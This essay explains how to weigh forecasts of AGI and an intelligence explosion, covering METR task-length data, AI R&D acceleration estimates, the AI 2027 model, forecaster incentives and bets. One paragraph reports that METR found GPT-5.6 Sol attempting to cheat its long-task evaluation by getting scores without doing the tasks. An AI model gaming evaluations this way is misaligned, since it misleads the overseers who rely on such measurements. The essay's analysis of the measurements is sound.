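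The curve doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that software can mark. The people METR times are new to each problem, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours, and someone who knew the project might need much less time.

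METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, only 31 of them took a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. With so few long tasks, a model that succeeds at most of them has too few failures to show the task length at which its chance of success drops to one half.

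On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new METR measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Forecasts made now should start from the new values. The 16 hours used below is the limit of the older set of tasks and is a poor guide to the limit of the best models.

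### From 16 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, or a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. The distance from 16 hours is

log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings,

and the forecast is that number multiplied by the doubling time. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196.5 days for models since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had suggested a value in between, with a pace that was possibly down to four months in 2024.

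The same calculation for 80% success starts from a shorter horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If that ratio also holds for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, its 80% horizon is about 2.9 hours, and a working month is 5.8 doublings away. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates, so the same doubling times apply.

| Doubling time | Days to a working month at 50% success | Days to a working month at 80% success |
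|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 300 | 520 |
| four months | 410 | 710 |
| 196.5 days | 665 | 1,150 |

Counted from May 2026, when METR posted its warning about 16 hours, the dates run from March 2027 to mid-2029. All six use the same organisation's data and the same exponential curve. A speaker can choose recent models and 50% success to get an early date, or the whole series and 80% success to get a late one. A careful forecaster gives the range or explains why they prefer one row.

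There is a case for relying on the recent models, since the older ones are less informative about how companies train AI today. But the post *METR Time Horizons* points out that the faster pace could also be an artefact of measuring coding, on which AI companies concentrate. The choice of tasks does affect the estimate. When METR enlarged its set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the older models' scores went down and GPT-5's went up.

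The scoring rule can matter even more. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating, meaning attempts to get the score without doing the task as intended, than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. These values are over four and a half doublings apart, a larger gap than the one between 16 hours and a working month. The higher value is also longer than a working month, so under the lenient rule the predicted event had already happened.

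Anyone who extends the curve to 2029 also assumes that companies will keep increasing what they spend, even though the curve does not include money or chips. The counterfactual test exposes this assumption, because it is hard to believe that horizons would have kept doubling on schedule if investors had lost interest in AI in 2022.

### The step from long tasks to a singularity

If the extrapolation is right, an AI model in 2027 or 2028 will succeed half the time at well-specified software tasks that would take a newcomer a month. But Good's intelligence explosion also needs a feedback loop in which AI does the research that improves AI.

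Such a loop sustains itself if AI speeds up research by more than the next improvement increases the research needed. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability makes research 1.5 times as fast, while the next doubling takes 1.3 times as much research. The next doubling then takes 1.3/1.5, or 87%, of the time of the last one, and progress keeps accelerating. If research becomes only 1.2 times as fast, the next doubling takes 8% longer than the last, and the feedback fades. A company that reports how much AI helps its researchers has therefore given only part of the evidence needed, because the report doesn't show how much more research the next doubling will take.

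Most of the companies' own figures measure effort rather than results. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. That shows either how much researchers value the agents or how freely they are allowed to use them.

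Success rates are more informative. OpenAI estimates from its own measurements that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Performance was uneven, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

The feedback loop depends on whether the models themselves are improving faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds since late 2024. OpenAI's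 figure is about 17% higher, but it comes from a slightly different index and a different period, so it is weak evidence of any acceleration. In the same report, OpenAI researchers say the key ideas behind two of the company's recent models still came mainly from people.

Anthropic's case is stronger. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same document. It said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but it omitted how close that estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks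 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then measured the acceleration, drawing on eleven weeks of unpaid work inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4. METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025,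 but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, did not cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast, and the estimate depends on unreleased models. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the report alarming, but he concedes that the public models alone fit a different pattern, a single jump in early 2026 with the same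 rate of progress before and after it.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but the public still has to take METR's well-informed view of what caused the acceleration largely on trust. Companies had a say in METR's other evaluations too. Anthropic could edit the summary that METR (2026) wrote on Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

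Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the doubling as given and estimates how much AI is helping the researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the removed evidence. A model's ability depends on its training compute and its algorithms. If the growth of compute did not change, the algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress varies with the square root of labour, so the researchers' effective labour must have risen by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find and estimates an increase of roughly ten times.

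That answer depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. In general,

labour uplift = (speed-up in algorithms)^(1/a),

where a is the weight of labour. Take a speed-up of 2.5. With a at 0.5, the uplift is about 6. With a at 0.7 it is under 4, and with a at 0.3 it is 21. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about twelve times, close to her figure. But METR treats those answers, from informal polls, as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

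Cotra writes in the subtitle that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". The argument for an explosion depends on that condition. METR's figure compares one period with another, and a single ratio cannot show whether the next one will be higher. METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress in the coming twelve months, but it changed its mind several times during the work and has no confidence in the conclusion. The most useful new evidence would be a series of such measurements. If the speed-up rose from two to three and then to five without a matching rise in compute, the case for a self-sustaining loop would be strong.

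### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes such a loop month by month. In the story, AI comes close to automating coding in early 2027, and superintelligence follows about a year later. The project also published several numerical forecasts with the scenario, one of which extended METR's time horizons until AI could do the work of the best programmers.

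In the faster version of that model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, then n doublings take

d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

months. The total never exceeds 10d, however large n becomes, so the horizon reaches infinity on a fixed date. The authors reasoned that ever longer tasks demand fewer new skills, since someone who can run a one-year project has little to learn before running a two-year one. That is a fair argument for some acceleration. It does not say how much, and the date depends on how much.

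A reader can test a model with accelerating doublings by changing an input that should matter, such as the starting horizon. If the first doubling takes four months, the formula goes from a horizon of 15 minutes to one working month in 25 months. Starting from one second, which is 900 times lower, it takes 35 months. With steady four-month doublings, the same change moves the answer from 38 months to 77. The measured ability of today's AI hardly affects the accelerating model's forecast.

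A critic who writes under the name titotal made this complaint in a long review of the model in June 2025. titotal also found little justification for that particular curve and showed that it fitted past data badly. METR's own comparison supports the last point, since an exponential curve fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which also reaches infinity on a fixed date. The data available when the model was built did not show the curve bending, though it could start to bend later.

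Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but still thought acceleration was likely. In December 2025 the group replaced it with the AI Futures Model, and a METR researcher has since published a simplified version, according to a progress report by METR (2026). The new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had, mainly because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would help researchers before that point. METR's findings at Anthropic, if they hold up, weaken that reason for delay, and the title of the group's November 2026 update again puts the explosion in 2027. A wise forecaster should revise a forecast in both directions as evidence comes in. These revisions also show how much the date depends on one poorly known quantity.

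In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland says that 2027 was roughly lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began writing the story in 2024. By publication his median had slipped somewhat later, but the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, and moving the story by a year or two would have meant a great deal of rewriting. The timeline forecast came late in the project and was mainly, in Lifland's words, "an explanation of our reasoning". Readers who took the model as independent support for the date were therefore counting the same judgement twice. Few published models come with such an open account, so it is worth asking of any model whether its date was chosen before the model was built.

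### The same standard for sceptics

Sceptical arguments need the same checking. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's curve and *AI 2027* greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He compares two trends, which a reader can check, and finds that the length of task AI can handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

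We can check this roughly against OpenAI's published success rates. If we treat the two-to-four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours long and the longer ones as 5.7 hours, and fit METR's kind of curve to each month's pair, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16 minutes. Two points are too few for a reliable curve, and the 80% figures are far below the shortest tasks in the data. Still, Naam seems to be right about the level, since 2.2 hours is far below 16 hours. Whether he is right about the pace depends on the success rate he chooses, as it does for the people he criticises. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed the mix of tasks they hand over as the agents improved. If they handed over harder work, the success rates understate the progress.

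The deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun and others defend a more sweeping claim, that language models cannot reach general intelligence. The usual argument is that a language model learns to predict the next word in a text, and text describes the world only indirectly. A system trained on text would therefore lack the grasp of the world, and the ability to plan in it, that general intelligence requires.

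This is a philosophical argument, and Armstrong and Sotala's treatment of Lucas shows how to examine one. They looked for the unstated assumption in his argument from Gödel sentences and found that Lucas assumed a real computer program behaves more like a perfect logician, who knows everything that follows from its axioms, than like a human. They added that nobody has written down a human's Gödel sentence, so nobody knows whether people could recognise that their own is true.

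The argument against language models has an unstated assumption too, that the task a system trains on limits what it can learn to do. That may be true, but it needs evidence. The term "language model" also needs a definition, because companies now train their models further by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and gets a reward for success. If the claim covers only systems trained just to predict text, it may be true, but it has little bearing on the systems companies are building. If it covers every system that contains a language model, it rules out a great deal, but the premise about text no longer supports it. A sceptic who switches from one meaning to the other when a new model succeeds at something makes the claim impossible to refute.

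Sceptics can make a better argument from how AI is trained. Reinforcement learning works well where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. If this causal model is right, AI should lag on work that needs judgement. METR's November update offers some support, according to Newsroom America. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The feedback loop also depends on choosing research directions, so this result matters more than a failure at an unrelated skill would.

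Poor scores on tasks that are hard to check show a weakness in late 2026, not a permanent limit. To support "cannot", the sceptic would need to show that these scores stay flat over several generations of models while scores on checkable tasks rise. Without that evidence, the sceptic is claiming that AI still needs an insight nobody has had. That may well be right, but a sceptic who adds "and it will take decades" is also predicting when someone will have the insight, and a late date is as hard to predict as an early one.

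## What the author stands to gain or lose

Even after a reader has checked the evidence, there will usually be some claims that no outsider can check, such as METR's view of what sped up research at Anthropic. The reader has only the author's word for these, and how far to trust it depends partly on what the author gains if people believe it.

### Interests on every side

Company heads have the most obvious interest. In February 2025 Sam Altman wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that AGI could come as early as 2026. Barfield (2025) writes in *Startups and academics clash* that such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars companies are spending on computing hardware and energy. Barfield also reports a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which over three-quarters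 of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

Academics also have a stake in whether bigger models are enough. If they are, a university group that can't afford the computers has less to contribute, and a researcher who has spent a career on another design chose the wrong one.

| Author | What the author wants people to believe | Likely effect on the forecast |
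|---|---|---|
| Company head raising capital | the company will soon have something very valuable | earlier |
| Company head facing regulation | the danger is distant or under control | later or milder |
| Safety group seeking a law | the danger is close and nobody is dealing with it | earlier and worse |
| Academic with a rival programme | current methods will fail | later |
| Author selling a book | something dramatic is coming, or everyone else is fooled | more extreme in either direction |
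| Critic with an audience | the enthusiasts are wrong again | later |

A company head may want investors to think that AGI is near and legislators to think that it is harmless. Even with no money at stake, anyone who has argued one side in public for ten years has a reputation to protect. Because such interests are common, readers need to know how much they distort forecasts. The best evidence comes from fields where the outcomes of many forecasts are already known.

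### Share recommendations and economic forecasts

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter manages the sale for a fee. The bank also employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. Analysts who helped to attract underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those who did not. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack (1999) studied 391 companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991. They found 214 "buy" recommendations within a year of the sale, 112 from the lead underwriter's analysts and 102 from analysts at other firms. They compared each share's return with that of companies of similar size.

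| Average return relative to similar companies | Underwriter's analyst said "buy" | Another firm's analyst said "buy" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Following year | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, whose owners most want good news. At 12 of the 14 biggest underwriters, the analysts' recommendations did better when their own bank had not managed the sale, so lack of skill doesn't explain the gap. Prices rose less when an underwriter's analyst said "buy", so investors seem to have allowed for some of the bias, but returns over the following year show that they did not allow for enough.

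Michaely and Womack also estimated how each kind of recommendation was related to returns over two years. A "buy" from an independent analyst was associated with a return about 30 percentage points higher. The estimate for a "buy" from the underwriter was negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The underwriters' advice was therefore worth roughly nothing to an investor, and doing the opposite would not have given a reliable advantage either.

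Insiders may also know more than anyone else. *Conflict or Credibility* argues that the analysts did, and that their research passed on good news from inside the company that the law made too difficult to communicate in other ways. Staff at AI companies may have a similar advantage, because they have used models that the public hasn't seen. But Michaely and Womack looked for signs of better information among the underwriters' analysts and found none. Analysts whose banks don't currently work for the company aren't necessarily independent either, because their banks may hope to win its business later, as Agrawal and Chen (2008) point out.

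Publicity is a different kind of interest, because it can pull forecasts in either direction. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled economists who earn more when their forecasts are accurate, and also when they bring their employer publicity by getting the number right. Everyone who gets it right shares the publicity. If the publicity is worth P, a forecaster who chooses the number x can expect

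P × f(x) / n(x),

where f(x) is the probability of x and n(x) is how many forecasters chose it.

Suppose fifty forecasters agree that growth next year has a 60% chance of being 2%, and a 20% chance each of being 1% or 3%. Those who predict correctly will share publicity worth P equally. If all fifty say 2%, each can expect 0.6P/50, or 0.012P. The first to switch to 3% would be the only one predicting it, and could expect 0.2P. Forecasters who care only about publicity will keep switching until thirty say 2%, ten say 1% and ten say 3%, when each can expect 0.02P. Twenty of the fifty are then publicly predicting growth rates that they privately think are only 20% likely.

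Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth that 129 firms gave to a newsletter between 1976 and 1995. Industrial companies, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, differed from the average forecast by 0.37 percentage points. Independent forecasters, who benefit most from being noticed, differed by 0.82. This gap fits the model, though people with unusual opinions may also be more likely to become independent forecasters. Over the whole period, the average forecast was more accurate than the forecasts of 37 of the 38 firms with long records.

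Laster and colleagues found almost no sign that forecasters in a given industry leaned towards high or low growth. Takatoshi Ito had earlier found that exchange-rate forecasts tended to favour the forecaster's employer. Laster and colleagues note that such a lean was easier to detect with exchange rates, because importers and exporters want them to move in opposite directions, whereas strong growth suits most firms.

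On this model, "AGI next year" and "AGI never" can both come from a wish for attention, and the average forecast deserves more trust than the loudest one. Singularity forecasters may exaggerate more than the economists did, because they get publicity on the day of the prediction, while an economist in the model gets it only by turning out to be right. Laster and colleagues mention a similar idea, the "Rolodex hypothesis", that journalists call people with extreme views whether or not those views turn out to be right.

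### Deliberate exaggeration and motivated belief

A speaker who privately thinks the probability is 60% but says 95% is exaggerating. Another speaker may sincerely believe 95% because a lower number would make their last ten years of work look pointless. This kind of motivated belief is hard to tell from exaggeration by looking at the forecasts.

Michaely and Womack considered whether the analysts were biased because they said what suited their bank or because they sincerely thought too highly of its clients. Companies may also have hired whichever bank sincerely thought most highly of them. Michaely and Womack asked 31 finance professionals whether the bias was strategic or honest over-enthusiasm. Of the 26 who replied, 23 said it was strategic, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. These answers are informed opinion and don't prove the analysts' motive.

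Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, showed that the standard tests have little power to distinguish an irrational forecaster from one who loses more from errors in one direction than in the other. For example, an economist whose employer punishes only forecasts that turn out too low would be rational to forecast high.

A reader has less reason to believe a forecast if the speaker doesn't believe it or believes it out of self-interest. Looking for signs of sincerity can expose the first kind of speaker, but the second will tell everyone the same thing and bet money on it.

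### How far an interested speaker should move a reader

The likelihood ratio measures how far a statement should move a listener. It is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability that the speaker would make it if it were false. The rule for using it is

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.

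Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will come soon, which is odds of 0.25. (All the figures here are invented.) A company head who needs investors would say "soon" with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.80 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.19, which raises the odds to 0.30 and the reader's belief to only 23%. A speaker with less at stake would say "soon" with probability 0.70 if it were true and 0.20 if it were not. That ratio is 3.5, which raises the reader's belief to 47%.

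The company head's statement is weak evidence for the claim. It would count against the claim only if the speaker were less likely to say "soon" when it was true than when it was false. A company close to AGI might keep quiet to avoid regulators, for example, but a reader would need some reason to think so. Otherwise, the speaker's interest justifies giving the statement little weight, but not believing the opposite. The same applies to a sceptic who would say "never" whatever the evidence.

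If five company heads with the same habits all said "soon", and their statements were independent, the reader's belief would rise to 37%. But they compete for the same investors and read the same reports, so the reader's belief should probably be much closer to 23%.

All this applies only to claims that the reader has to take on trust. Evidence that the reader can check is just as good whoever supplies it, although a speaker with a stake in the prediction may have left out other evidence.

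### Statements against interest

The same invented figures show why people pay attention when someone speaks against their own interest. The company head would say "not soon" with probability 0.05 if AGI were near and 0.20 if it were not, so hearing it should lower the reader's belief that AGI is near from 20% to 6%. The same words from the speaker with less at stake would lower it only to 9%.

By this reasoning, a company head who warns that AI could be catastrophic ought to be very convincing, but Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt whom Barfield quotes, disagrees. He thinks companies need their large investments to pay off, and that by giving this warning they tell customers that their product is immensely powerful and that only they can be trusted with it. The warning may also lead to rules that a large company can afford and its smaller rivals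 can't.

The obvious objection to treating these warnings as advertising is that they attract regulators and frighten customers, and a company could boast about its models without mentioning human extinction. People who don't sell AI models, including Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, also warn of the dangers. So a person can hold this view without having a product to sell, but we can't conclude from this that a particular company head holds it.

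A general warning is weak evidence of sincerity because it may help or harm the company. A specific admission against the speaker's own interests is better evidence. Examples include OpenAI's figure on how often people had to help its agents, and the ten investment bankers who attributed their own profession's bias to strategy. Similarly, a sceptic could admit that a model has done what he said it could not do, and a safety campaigner could say that the danger now looks further off.

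### Consistency across audiences and over time

Politicians sometimes promise different things to different voters, and forecasters can do the same. To check, write down the event, date and probability that a speaker has given to each audience, and look for differences that new evidence doesn't explain. Altman's public statements about AGI show how this works:

- In November 2024, Robb (2024), in *Sam Altman AGI Prediction Boldly Claims Machines Will Think Like Us*, reported that Altman expected AI to match human intelligence within a year.
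- In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. The headline of TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) made this a prediction for 2025. In the passage that the article quotes, he said only that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year.
- The same month, he admitted to Bloomberg Businessweek that he had once given a "totally random" date for AGI, which was 2025. According to NDTV's *Be Wary Of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak*, he made a new AGI prediction in the same interview.
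- Later that month, he tried to calm rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, as Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, reported.
- In September 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying he would be "very surprised" if there were no extraordinarily capable models by 2030 that do things people can't.

Altman's admission that he picked 2025 at random is the most useful item. A random date is not evidence, so anyone who moved towards 2025 because he named it should move back. His later dates may not be random, but the admission is a good reason to ask how he arrived at them. In his favour, he volunteered it, and calming the rumours did not help the hype, although a company also has reason not to disappoint its customers.

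It is hard to say whether the 2030 statement is a retreat from 2025, because the predicted event has changed. Models that do things people can't do may fall well short of AGI or go well beyond it.

Changing a forecast as evidence comes in, as the AI Futures Project did, is not a bad sign, but giving different audiences different dates is more suspicious. Comparing public and private statements is most informative, though readers rarely see both. Anthropic, for example, said "not yet by a factor of 2" in public and gave a fuller estimate in a private document.

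### Bets

Bets are supposed to make exaggeration expensive, but some reveal very little. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan, the optimist, had to pay first because nobody could collect after the end of the world. Under the published terms (Caplan, 2017), the world has not ended if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface.

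Money that doubles in 13 years earns a yearly return of

2^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 5.5%

after inflation. Caplan therefore called it mainly a bet that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan.

To see what the bet says about Yudkowsky's beliefs, let q be his probability that AI ends the world by 2030, and r the real interest rate at which he could otherwise borrow. If he cares only about the expected amount of money, the bet is worth taking when

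200 × (1 − q) < 100 × (1 + r)¹³.

If Caplan's opponent could borrow at 2%, he had to put the chance of doom above about 35% to expect a gain from the bet. If his rate was above 5.5%, he would gain even if he thought the world was perfectly safe. Someone who could earn only 2% elsewhere should have taken Caplan's side even with a 30% chance of doom, so the bet doesn't show how confident Caplan was either. Another commenter thought the biggest uncertainty was whether anyone would remember to settle it.

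Yudkowsky warned against reading much into his bet with Caplan, writing that it did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, and he had joked to himself about using Caplan's luck to keep the world from ending.

Doom bets with shorter terms are more informative. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes one that Caplan made later with the same deadline. He paid $250 and will get back $500, again adjusted for inflation. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the optimist gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation since April 2024. That is a real interest rate of about 20% a year. If Colbourn could have borrowed at 5%, the bet made financial sense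 only if he put the chance of extinction above 40%. But he may have thought the money would do more good at PauseAI in 2024 than in 2028.

Either side can collect if the bet is about something other than the end of the world. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The previous peak must be at least a year old, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans will count as population, even if official statistics come to include AI systems.

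At odds of four to one, MacAskill's side gains on average if the chance of explosive growth is above 20%, and Moll's side gains if it is below. But a dollar may be worth less to people in a much richer world. If it were worth half as much, the break-even chance would be 33%. So accepting the bet may take more confidence in explosive growth than the odds suggest.

We can also learn much more about one side of a bet than the other. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the sceptic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on ten tasks for AI. If AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage should expect to come out ahead only if he is more than 91% sure of winning, so accepting these terms showed strong confidence. Marcus should accept if he gives Brundage any chance below 91%, so his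 acceptance is only weak evidence that he is a sceptic.

Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance in January 2025. On that estimate his expected loss was about $16,000, though AI has improved a lot since then. One reader of Marcus and Brundage objected that some of the tasks, such as making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, go well beyond AGI. If so, Brundage could lose even if AGI arrives on time.

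An offer to bet is weaker evidence of belief than a bet. When Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025, Marcus challenged him, and an investor raised the offer to $10 million (Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*). A public challenge brings the challenger attention even if nobody accepts. We could not have learned much about Musk's beliefs from a refusal, because $10 million is small compared with what he has at stake in his companies.

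Shares in an AI company are a less serious bet on a forecast than a direct bet on the event, which pays only if the forecast comes true. The shares can rise as soon as other people believe the forecast, and the owner can sell before anyone finds out whether it was right.

### Interest rates as evidence

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish apply reasoning like Caplan's to the whole bond market. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders would then demand higher returns, and borrowers would be willing to pay them. In a simple model, the real interest rate is

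r = ρ + θg + m,

where ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth in people's spending, θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer, and m is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 15%, it rises to 16%. If they expect ordinary growth but a 5% chance of extinction each year, it rises to 8%.

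If investors expected an AI boom or an AI catastrophe soon, long-term real interest rates should be unusually high. In 2023 three economists concluded that rates were far too low for investors to be expecting either. The argument is attractive because bond investors have a lot of money at risk and don't need an audience.

There are several objections to using interest rates as evidence about the singularity. Investors may not have thought about it, and the few who have may be unable to move the market. An investor who correctly predicts a boom may have to wait years for others to agree, and one who correctly predicts extinction won't live to enjoy the profit. People who fear losing their jobs to AI might save more, which would push rates down. Rates also change for other reasons, including government debt and central-bank policy, so even a large rise would be hard to interpret. AI companies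 could cause one just by borrowing heavily to build data centres.

Low interest rates are some evidence that investors don't expect a singularity soon, but they don't show whether a particular author is sincere. To judge sincerity, it would be more useful to know whether the author's own saving and borrowing fit the forecast.

### Predictions that change their own outcome

A forecast about AI can affect how AI develops. If investors believe that AGI is near, they pay for more chips and researchers, and AGI may arrive sooner. Moore's law may have held partly because chip makers used it as a target. A warning can delay AGI by persuading governments or companies to slow down.

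A forecaster can still make an honest forecast, but has to allow for its effect. Suppose AGI by 2035 would have a 20% chance if nobody made a forecast, and each ten points of announced probability attract enough money to add three points to that chance. If the forecaster announces a, the true chance becomes 0.20 + 0.30a. The announcement is accurate only if a equals the true chance, which happens at about 29%. A company head who announces 90% raises the true chance to 47%, so the forecast makes AGI by 2035 more likely but is still far too confident.

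Now suppose a disaster has a 50% chance if nobody gives a warning, and every ten percentage points of announced risk prompt enough caution to lower the true risk by four. An announcement of about 36% is accurate, because it matches the risk that remains after people react to it. A campaigner who announces 90% lowers the true risk to 14%. If the disaster doesn't happen, the campaigner gets a very poor Brier score of 0.81, even though the exaggeration may have prevented it.

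A campaigner who inflates a number, even in the belief that it is the right thing to do, risks being found out. People who learn of the exaggeration will discount the next warning, which may be accurate. The inflated warning may also attract investors, since a technology that could soon overpower humanity sounds valuable to own. The campaigner can't be sure that legislators will act on the warning before investors do.

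Because a forecast can be self-defeating, a forecaster whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can also claim to have prevented it. To rule out this excuse, a forecaster can state two probabilities in advance, one if people carry on as before and one if they take specified precautions. Marcus Williams's three-year estimate already gives the first. If the date passes safely, readers can check whether the precautions were taken. A campaigner who takes credit should be able to point to a law, a delayed model or a cut in spending that followed the warning.

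## What profession and personality tell about a forecaster

Forecasters with nothing to gain can still be biased by the field they chose or the way they think. Critics often attack opponents on these grounds, as in "he's only a philosopher" or "she never admits a mistake". The evidence that either one affects accuracy is patchier than these critics imply, and part of the best-known evidence is wrong.

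### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tried to find out whether experts know when AI will arrive. They used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI. The database held 257 predictions made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI.

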